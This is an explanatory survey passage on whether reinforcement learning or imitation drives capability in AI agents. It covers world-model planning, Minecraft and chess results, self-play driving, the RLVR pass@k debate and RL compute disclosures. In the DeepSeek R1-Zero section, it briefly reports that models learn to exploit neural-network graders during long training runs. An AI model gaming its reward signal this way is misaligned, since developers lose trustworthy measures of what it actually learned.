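A developer can avoid rewards by specifying the desired result. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) gave a robot arm a photograph of the desired result, and the arm searched for actions that a world model predicted would produce that result. The team was mostly from Meta and included Yann LeCun, so the system is close to his view that prediction should provide most of an agent's knowledge.

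They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to fill in hidden parts of a clip. It predicts an abstract summary of the missing part instead of its pixels, so it can ignore details that no one could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. They then froze this network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, to predict the next summary from the current one and the robot's movement. The second network trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from the DROID dataset, without labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

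To choose a movement, the system solves

$$a^\star_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \big\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \big\rVert_1$$

where $s$ is the position of the robot's hand, $z$ and $z_{\text{goal}}$ are the summaries of the current and goal images, and $P$ is the predicted summary after $T$ movements. The planner samples candidate movements, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new candidates around them, and repeats. The robot makes the first movement and the process starts again. Although the recordings came from people steering the arm, the system never learns to copy their choices.

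The researchers compared it with Octo, a cloned policy that they had trained further on DROID. They tested both in two laboratories that do not appear in the recordings, with 20 trials per task:

| Task | Octo (cloning) | V-JEPA 2 (planning) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
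| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The differences are large, but the two systems also had very different pretraining, so planning may not explain all of them. A comparison with another world model, Cosmos, shows how much the quality and speed of the predictions matter. Cosmos generates full video images and took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. When the robot used Cosmos to plan, it never managed to pick up an object and place it.

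For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also did the part of the planning that needed foresight, by supplying three goal images: the object in the robot's grip, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner switched between them after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one movement ahead. Given just the final image, such a planner might not reach for the object first, because reaching for it doesn't make the scene look more like the goal.

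Looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options per step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model had to infer from the image which direction each movement would go.

### Practising inside a world model

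RL can use a world model to train a policy in advance, so the agent doesn't have to search before every action. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) used this method to train Dreamer 4, the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI's contractors had recorded for VPT.

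Training had three stages:

1. A network with two billion parameters learned to predict the next video frames from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The researchers continued training it on the same recordings to predict the player's actions and the reward.
3. The policy played inside the world model, starting from recorded situations, and RL made the more successful actions more likely. A penalty kept the policy close to the cloned one.

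Reward came from the recordings, which note events such as mining a log. The researchers turned these events into pass-or-fail rewards for 20 small tasks. They also wrote a list of 25 steps leading to a diamond, starting with ten logs and twenty planks, and the agent received one step at a time. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 one-hour games in which each agent obtained an item:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
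|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, without the list of steps | 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| The same, then RL in the world model | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Learning to predict outcomes before cloning raised the agent's success rate at making an iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. This worked better than starting from Gemma 3, a model of images and text that had trained on far more data. Some of the gain may come from extra footage, since the world model trained on all the recordings and the plain cloned agent only on the relevant parts. RL then raised the success rate to 29%, although it changed only the small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate future reward. RL made almost no difference on the easy items, but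 only the agent trained with it ever found a diamond. Without the hand-written list, the agent cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of games.

Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in only 0.7% of 1,000 games, compared with almost 20% for VPT's RL agent, but that agent had practised extensively in the real game. Dreamer 4's world model also has a memory of less than ten seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

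An agent that practises in a world model learns to account for luck correctly as long as the model gets the odds right, because the agent experiences imagined losses as well as wins. Whether the model gets the odds right depends on the recordings used to train it. A model trained only on winning gambles would predict that every gamble wins. Hafner and colleagues gave the policy extra recordings of players completing a task, but left these out of the world model's training to avoid making its predictions too optimistic.

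The world model needed few recorded actions. When the researchers gave it all the video but only 100 hours of actions, its predictions were at least 85% as accurate as with all the actions, on two measures of image quality. A version trained without any actions from two of the game's three worlds still predicted the effects of actions there about three-quarters as well or better. A model that predicts outcomes can therefore learn a great deal from ordinary video, which has no recorded actions for a policy to copy.

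A world model doesn't need human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version that learned entirely from its own play. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, though simplified crafting controls made the task easier than VPT's. When the researchers stopped either reward or outcome prediction from shaping the network's internal representation of the game, they found that the agent relied mostly on outcome prediction, although reward still determined what it tried to do.

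### How copying can exceed every demonstrator

A copy can be better than each of the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network to predict moves in recorded chess games and found that it sometimes played better than any player in its data. The key was how they chose moves from its predictions. A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how strongly the choice favours likely moves:

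$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose each player finds the best move 60% of the time and makes each of four mistakes 10% of the time. A network that imitates the players exactly also plays the best move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it plays the best move 90% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. A low temperature works like a majority vote because the players choose the best move more often than any one mistake.

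The same setting makes play worse if players tend to make the same mistake. If 55% of them choose one bad move and 45% the best one, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the best move's share to 40%. Lowering the temperature also helps little when the model copies a single consistent player, because no other players cancel out that player's errors. This fits the Atari results of Tuyls and colleagues, in which the cloned policies' scores levelled off at the score of the one agent they copied.

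Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging *skill denoising* and describe two other ways to surpass the demonstrators. In *skill selection*, a model follows whichever expert is best in each situation, for example by learning openings from one player and endgames from another. In *skill generalization*, it combines what different experts know to do something none of them could. They studied all three with simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and found that diversity among the experts helped.

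A network trained to copy people can therefore outperform any one of them, which weakens the simplest version of the argument that imitation stops at human level. But a majority vote can only choose a move that players already favour. If almost everyone rejects a strong move, lowering the temperature makes the network even less likely to play it.

### Chess labels that came from search

Supervised learning has reached a much higher level in chess, but with labels from a chess engine rather than from people. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. It then played at grandmaster level against people by choosing the move with the highest predicted value, without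 looking ahead.

The people in those games supplied only the positions, and Stockfish evaluated the moves by examining huge numbers of possible continuations. The network learned to approximate the result of that search in one step, so this is distillation from a stronger player. The network's strength is good evidence that a model can learn expert judgement through prediction, but not that copying people produces a grandmaster.

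*Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same data to measure how much of the search a network can replace. The original network had already solved more chess puzzles than the game-playing system AlphaZero did without search. A new network, trained on targets that represented the win estimates in a better way, nearly matched AlphaZero with a search of 400 simulations per move.

### From human games to self-play

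AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by predicting the moves of strong human players. DeepMind then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. AlphaZero used no human games and started from random play. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), it trained on millions of games against itself and used a search to choose its moves.

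Most of AlphaZero's learning steps look like supervised prediction. In each position, its network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search uses these suggestions to look ahead and usually finds a better distribution of moves, $\pi_{\text{search}}$. After the game, the network trains to predict both the search's choices and the final result $z$:

$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a)\,\log p_\theta(a)$$

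Here $v$ is the network's estimate of the result and $p_\theta$ gives its suggested moves. The second term is behaviour cloning with the search as the demonstrator, but this demonstrator improves as the network does. The results of the games keep the estimates tied to winning. AlphaZero could surpass human players because it created its own teacher from only the rules of the game and a definition of winning.

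Self-play also adjusts the difficulty of training. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the opponents improve along with the agent, so it faces harder problems without anyone having to design them.

Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to driving. One policy controlled all the simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and learned from reward without human demonstrations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that, in a test among copies of itself, the policy covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle collided or left the road. The paper describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with open software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but the resulting policies did not perform as well.

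Gigaflow shows that self-play can work beyond board games, but its simulated world was simpler than a real road. The maps were synthetic, and all road users moved according to the same equations. *Pictura* (2026) adds that the agents received exact information about their surroundings, which a car's sensors can rarely provide. Several newer systems address these gaps. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians different ways of moving and different rewards, still without demonstrations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies that see images, but replaces RL with a method based on DAgger because RL would need too much experience with such large networks.

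Real roads also contain people, who don't behave like copies of the agent. A good action in traffic depends on what other drivers expect, whereas a winning move in chess is good whether or not a human would play it. Agents that train only with each other can settle on habits that people don't share. For example, self-play cars could learn to drive safely on the left in a country that drives on the right. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence as one of the main obstacles to using self-play in real vehicles. Its method rewards the policy partly for behaving as a model of human driving predicts, so the agent still relies on imitation to learn what other people will do and expect.

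## Does reinforcement learning teach language models anything new?

AlphaZero started from random play, so it must have gained all its skill at board games during RL. A language model has already learned to predict trillions of tokens of text when RL begins, so it is much harder to tell whether RL teaches the model something new or only gets it to use what it already knew.

### Reward without demonstrations

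Much of this debate began with R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only by predicting text. Developers usually train such a model on worked answers before RL, but DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model explored.

Simple rules set the rewards. A maths answer had to match the known answer, and a program had to pass its tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between marker tags, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

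R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps of GRPO. A majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. As training went on, the model wrote much longer answers and more often checked its earlier steps and tried alternative approaches.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, from the same base in four stages. The table compares them on AIME, on IF-Eval (following precise instructions) and on ArenaHard (answering users' questions well), in percent:

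| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after supervised training on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Then RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Then supervised training on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Then RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

The first round of RL added 15 points to R1's score on AIME, a mathematics test, and almost nothing to its score on IF-Eval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. If RL only adjusted conduct, instruction following should have improved more than mathematics. The final round, which included rewards from models of human preferences, did mostly improve conduct.

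DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's ability partly to pretraining on a large amount of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions that RL could select from. It also acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from stronger models.

DeepSeek found that training smaller models to imitate R1's answers worked better than training them with RL. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after its own RL run, but 72.6% after supervised training on R1's answers. However, RL had helped improve the answers that R1 produced.

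### More reliable, or able to solve more?

R1-Zero's gain on AIME could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To separate these explanations, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several Qwen and Llama models before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. They gave each version many attempts at the same problems.

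If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 0.92. If RL raises the success rate to 90%, pass@1 rises from 0.01 to 0.9, but pass@256 rises only from 0.92 to nearly 1. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

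RL can even improve one while making the other worse. Suppose a test has just two problems:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern on real mathematics, programming and visual problems. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at $k = 128$. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

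They also found that the base model solved nearly all the AIME problems that its RL-trained version solved. The base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. Changing the RL algorithm made little difference. Sampling more randomly from the RL-trained model helped slightly, so its loss of variety explains only part of the decline.

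A model distilled from R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every value of $k$. A teacher can provide solutions that the student would hardly ever find, while RL can reinforce them only after the student produces them.

High pass@k is useful when a program can check answers quickly, because a developer can generate 256 answers and keep one that passes. It is less useful when the first attempt has to be right, such as when a user receives only one answer or an agent sends a payment.

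### The problem of lucky guesses

On problems with short answers, pass@k can also reward guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform guesses would include the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, and if faulty reasoning reaches the right number once in 50 attempts, pass@256 is above 99% without any valid reasoning. Counting these lucky answers probably favours base models, because their answers vary more.

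Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the models' reasoning was valid on problems they rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. On AIME it had one for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the RL-trained model had one for four of six. So only a minority of the successes were lucky. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program hardly ever passes a full set of tests by chance.

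### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can learn to solve new problems during RL even if its pass@256 falls, because it may lose the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, and these losses offset more of the gains as training went on.

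The same work trained models using only problems with a particular success rate. RL on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while RL on problems with more successes could lower it. RL has the most to add on the problems with no successes, even though some of them may already be solvable. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem will fail eight times in a row 92% of the time.

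In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that, across the models and benchmarks they tested, models stopped solving more questions after RL than they started solving. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that RL helps when the model's most common answer is right, but can remove a correct answer that the model gives only occasionally. The evidence for this explanation comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

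Model size may matter too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) repeated the comparison with RL-trained models called Guru. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its RL-trained version as $k$ grew, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did. The paper also found that RL on other subjects could improve performance in mathematics, which suggests that much of the improvement in mathematics came from ability the base model already had.

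### Longer training and more attempts

Another possible reply is that the RL runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025), which introduced a recipe for much longer runs, argued that they can take a model beyond what its base version could do. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With the usual 16 attempts per problem, nearly 134 hours of further training brought small gains, then stagnation and decline, but with 512 attempts per problem the model began to improve again.

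The pass@k formula suggests why. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain a success only 15% of the time, while a group of 512 will contain one 99% of the time. The extra attempts let the model learn from problems that would otherwise provide almost no reward. But the comparison used average scores on mathematics, programming and puzzles, so it shows that more RL can help without establishing that the model gained new abilities.

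Problems that a model never solves are a harder case, because GRPO gets no signal from them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a family of such problems, starting with a reward that gave partial credit. This raised the model's success rate above zero, but it stayed under 1%. Training then switched to a pass-or-fail reward, and the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps before rising suddenly. Pass@k ultimately improved by nearly 100 percentage points.

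That is strong evidence that RL can teach a model to solve problems it previously couldn't solve in any practical number of attempts. It also shows why a standard run may fail to do so, since this one would have looked like a failure if it had been stopped at step 400. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that arranging problems into a curriculum is another way around the missing signal.

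### Combining old skills

A model that learns to solve a new problem may already have had the skills needed. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats combining such skills as a new skill. It tests whether RL can teach this skill, using tasks that the model could not have seen in pretraining.

They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as `func_16`. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another reverses a string. Applying the first and then the second to "tihess" gives "sehit". A Level 1 problem uses one function, a Level 2 problem combines two, and so on.

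Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately by supervised training. The researchers then split the functions into two sets, trained the model on combinations from one set and tested it on combinations from the other. They gave the model only the functions' names during this stage.

RL on single functions hardly helped with combinations of three or more. RL on Level 2 problems raised accuracy at Level 3 from 5% to about 30%, and at Level 4 from 1% to 15%. At Level 5, the advantage over the model before RL grew from 4 points at pass@1 to about 25 at pass@1024, whereas Yue and colleagues found that the advantage shrank as $k$ grew. It also shrank on Levels 1 and 2, which the model could already solve fairly often.

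The researchers compared RL with *rejection fine-tuning*, which generates solutions, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. With the same starting model and Level 2 problems, it reached only 15% at Level 2 and never exceeded 2.6% at Level 3, compared with 64% and 27% for RL. This is good evidence that the training method matters, but it doesn't compare reward with pure imitation, because rejection fine-tuning also uses a reward when it checks which solutions are correct. Unlike RL, it has no way to make failed attempts less likely. It also trained on a large batch of saved solutions before generating new ones, while the RL run generated new attempts for every update.

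The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on string problems alone raised accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown through supervised training. Without that training, the transfer failed completely.

Later results conflict on whether RL can start this kind of combination or only extend it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of problems in finite-field arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. RL substantially improved performance on chains of three to five parts when supervised training had included two-part chains, but brought no improvement when that training had covered only the separate skills. The conflict with Yuan and colleagues may be due to the problems used at the start of RL. They started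 with pairs of functions, which their model sometimes got right. *Select and Improve* started with longer chains, where a model that has never combined skills may have no successes to reinforce.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from program-writing tasks. A handful of supervised examples that the model couldn't solve by a shortcut taught it to combine operations, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. RL preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

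Results on ordinary mathematics problems favour RL. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 40% accuracy after RL on the original problems and 69% after RL on the pairs. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 78%. Both versions of each model had RL, so the improvement came from choosing problems that required using one answer to solve the next.

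Pretraining remains just as important. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled setting that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training. RL seems to work best when the model has already learned the separate skills through prediction and occasionally combines them correctly.

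### Agents that take many steps

Most of the evidence against RL comes from models that answer a question in one go. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might give different results. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on programming, software functions, databases and FrozenLake, a grid game where the player avoids holes in the ice. The RL-trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts increased. The terminal agents trained with ActObs also solved tasks after RL that they hadn't solved before.

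Zhu and colleagues put Qwen3-4B and its RL-trained version in the same situations and compared 16 possible next actions from each. For FrozenLake they calculated the exact value of every action, and for programming they ran tests on the code. Although RL had improved the models, the RL-trained version surprisingly chose better on average in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in programming.

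The RL-trained version did much better than the original model after a mistake. When the researchers inserted a wrong action first, it made the better next choice in about two-thirds of situations on both tasks. It then completed 51.3% of the FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6% for the original. In programming, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%.

This supports Betker's argument that RL teaches models to recover from errors that competent demonstrators rarely make. It also fits how GRPO assigns credit. When a rollout passes, GRPO gives a mistake the same credit as the recovery, so the agent has more reason to learn to recover than to avoid the mistake. In one programming run, the average quality of individual steps fell while success on whole tasks rose.

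An agent needs time to recover from mistakes, so the benefit depended on how many turns it had. With a tight turn limit, RL's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it vanished or reversed. Training with varied limits reduced this problem. For irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, an agent that makes more mistakes but recovers well could be worse than the original.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the original model was to produce the RL-trained agent's behaviour. On Terminal-Bench, the original model gave the agent's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. These differences compounded over a whole successful rollout, and the RL-trained model gave the complete text a probability about $e^{228}$ times higher than the original model did. The original model can therefore be essentially certain never to produce a sequence even when each step is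 plausible. This ratio overstates the difference in ability, however, because it depends on the exact wording of the agent's reasoning, and the original model might succeed using other words.

### What training does to other abilities

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared how well models trained with supervised fine-tuning and RL handled changed rules or unfamiliar visual conditions. It used GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and a navigation task with street images. RL improved performance under the new conditions, while supervised training tended to make the model memorise the rules from training. However, the RL models had gone through supervised training first, because without it their answers weren't consistent enough in format for RL to work.

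How much better RL generalizes than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends on the training data as well as the loss. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) treats the difference as largely a data problem and reduces it by filtering the supervised examples. RL in effect filters its own data, since GRPO gets no training signal from problems that the model always passes or always fails. Comparing RL with SFT on unfiltered data therefore tests the selection of examples along with the loss.

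On-policy data may also protect older abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that online RL, which trains on the model's own fresh attempts, forgets less than supervised training. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model $\pi$ succeeds at a new task with probability $p$. Among all policies that always succeed, the one closest to $\pi$ keeps its successful answers in their original proportions and drops the failures:

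$$\pi'(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{p} \ \text{ for successful } y, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved. For a task that the model already passes half the time, it is 1 bit. Demonstrations from someone else may use wording and methods that the model rarely produces. If matching them adds half a bit per token, the policy moves 500 bits over a 1,000-token answer, and much of that may be unrelated to success.

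In practice, RL often goes past this ideal policy and keeps strengthening a few successful answers at the expense of others. The model can then fail, even at high $k$, on problems it could solve before RL. RL may reduce the variety of a model's solutions even if it damages unrelated abilities less than supervised training does.

### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

RL also appears to change less of the network than developers had assumed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that RL leaves many parameters unchanged even when it can update all of them. This agrees with the experiments in which tiny adapters captured most of RL's benefit.

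Some weights may be counted as unchanged only because their changes were too small to register. Computers often store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes, and developers tend to use smaller learning rates for RL. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, used $10^{-6}$ for RL and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for rejection fine-tuning.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the networks' internals instead, and its results also support a modest view of RL. It found that RL improved behaviour by changing which outputs the model favoured, while leaving its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The finding concerns arithmetic, so it may not hold for agents that learn from long interactions.

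But a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. A network scores a possible token by multiplying each of thousands of internal values by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose there are 4,096 values, each 1 or −1, and training shifts every weight by 0.001 in the direction that favours the token. The score rises by about 4.1, which is enough to raise the token's probability from 1% to about 38%. The network uses the same weights at every step, so a slightly stronger tendency to check its work can affect thousands of decisions in one rollout.

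Even if RL only made existing actions more reliable, it could also enable a model to complete long tasks that it would otherwise almost never complete. Suppose a task needs ten correct actions in a row, and the model chooses each correctly 1% of the time. By the standard of pass@256, it can already perform every step, but it will complete the whole task about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, too rarely for any practical amount of sampling to find a success. If RL raises the probability of each correct action to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time.

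Without RL, the agent could achieve the same result through repeated attempts if it could check each action and undo the wrong ones. It would need about 1,000 tries in all, or 100 per step, compared with a total of about 11 after RL raised the success rate per step to 90%. That might be practical in a programming task with good tests. When the only check comes at the end, or a wrong action can't be undone, the agent has to be reliable from the start.

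## How large a part does reinforcement learning play in today's leading agents?

Developers have greatly increased the compute they use for RL since 2024, but the leading companies publish few figures. Compute is only one measure of RL's role in an agent, because a training stage that uses little compute can still have a large effect on the agent's ability or conduct.

### What developers disclose about compute

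DeepSeek has published the fullest figures, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and in *DeepSeek-R1*. For xAI's Grok 4, the best available estimate comes from Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), who read it from a chart in the company's launch video. Exact figures from 2026 are rare, but *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the processor time for each stage of training a model for Indian languages. A GPU-hour in this table is one hour of work by one processor:

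| Model | Compute | Relative to pretraining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% | All post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.8% | RL only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46,000 GPU-hours | 1.7% | Training after R1-Zero, including supervised stages and the creation of examples |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not given | Over 10% | All post-training |
| Grok 4 | Not given | About equal | RL only, on Ord's reading |
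| Indic-first model | 763 GPU-hours | 2.2% | The final RL run, compared with continued pretraining of an existing model |

A low figure for post-training compute can leave out RL that the developer carried out on another model. DeepSeek-V3's post-training used almost no compute, but it included distilling reasoning ability from the R1 series, which DeepSeek had trained with RL.

The totals also differ in whether they include failed runs. The Indic-first list leaves out tests and discarded runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, includes trials and reports about nine days for supervised training, preference training and RL together. For supervised training alone, the developers tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. They ran many trials because there is less theory to guide choices after pretraining than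 during it, particularly in RL.

xAI said that it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (July 2025). This compares two RL runs, so it doesn't give RL's share of the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million GPU-hours, partly by assuming how far xAI had scaled up from Grok 3. If Ord and Epoch AI are both right, RL took about 123 million of those hours, roughly 1,200 times as many as R1-Zero's RL run.

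OpenAI discloses much less. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said it built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. The number of GPUs doesn't show how OpenAI divided their time between prediction and RL.

OpenAI's safety announcements give some indirect evidence. In August 2026, the company said it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company delayed some larger RL runs for future versions of Astra while it made their training environment more secure, and that it restarted the large run on 28 August. RL is clearly a major part of OpenAI's plans, but the company gave no compute figure for the run, and "largest"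 compares it only with other RL runs.

None of these disclosures confirms Vedder's statement that RL environments now take up most of the compute used to train language models. The published shares have risen from under 4% to about half, if Ord's reading of the Grok 4 chart is right, and the companies with the newest models could be devoting a larger share to RL without disclosing it.

GPU-hours probably overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because processors spend much of their time during RL generating rollouts, which usually uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. Counting examples gives a different result. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), agents first imitated 1,198 successful rollouts by a stronger model. The default RL stage then made five passes over 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each task per pass, so the policy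 learned from about 40,000 of its own rollouts.

### What more RL compute buys

A large RL budget would mean little if the extra training achieved nothing. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how language models improve as RL continues. They trained the models mainly on mathematics problems and tested them every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the average pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ with this formula:

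$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling it approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply it improves. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. With $B = 2$, about the value for the researchers' own recipe, ScaleRL, a model makes 80% of the possible gain with twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ in compute and 94% with four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

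Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and its forecast closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. They also found that some recipes that led at first had lower ceilings, so a short run can be misleading.

Several things besides the amount of RL affected the performance ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised it, although they slowed early progress. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, used only a sixth as much RL compute as the 8-billion-parameter model and still did better. The starting model therefore affects both how quickly RL improves performance and how much improvement is possible.

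The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so after the curve flattens, RL on harder problems or in new environments could still improve the model. It is uncertain whether the same curve describes agents that take many turns, which Khatri and colleagues left to future work.

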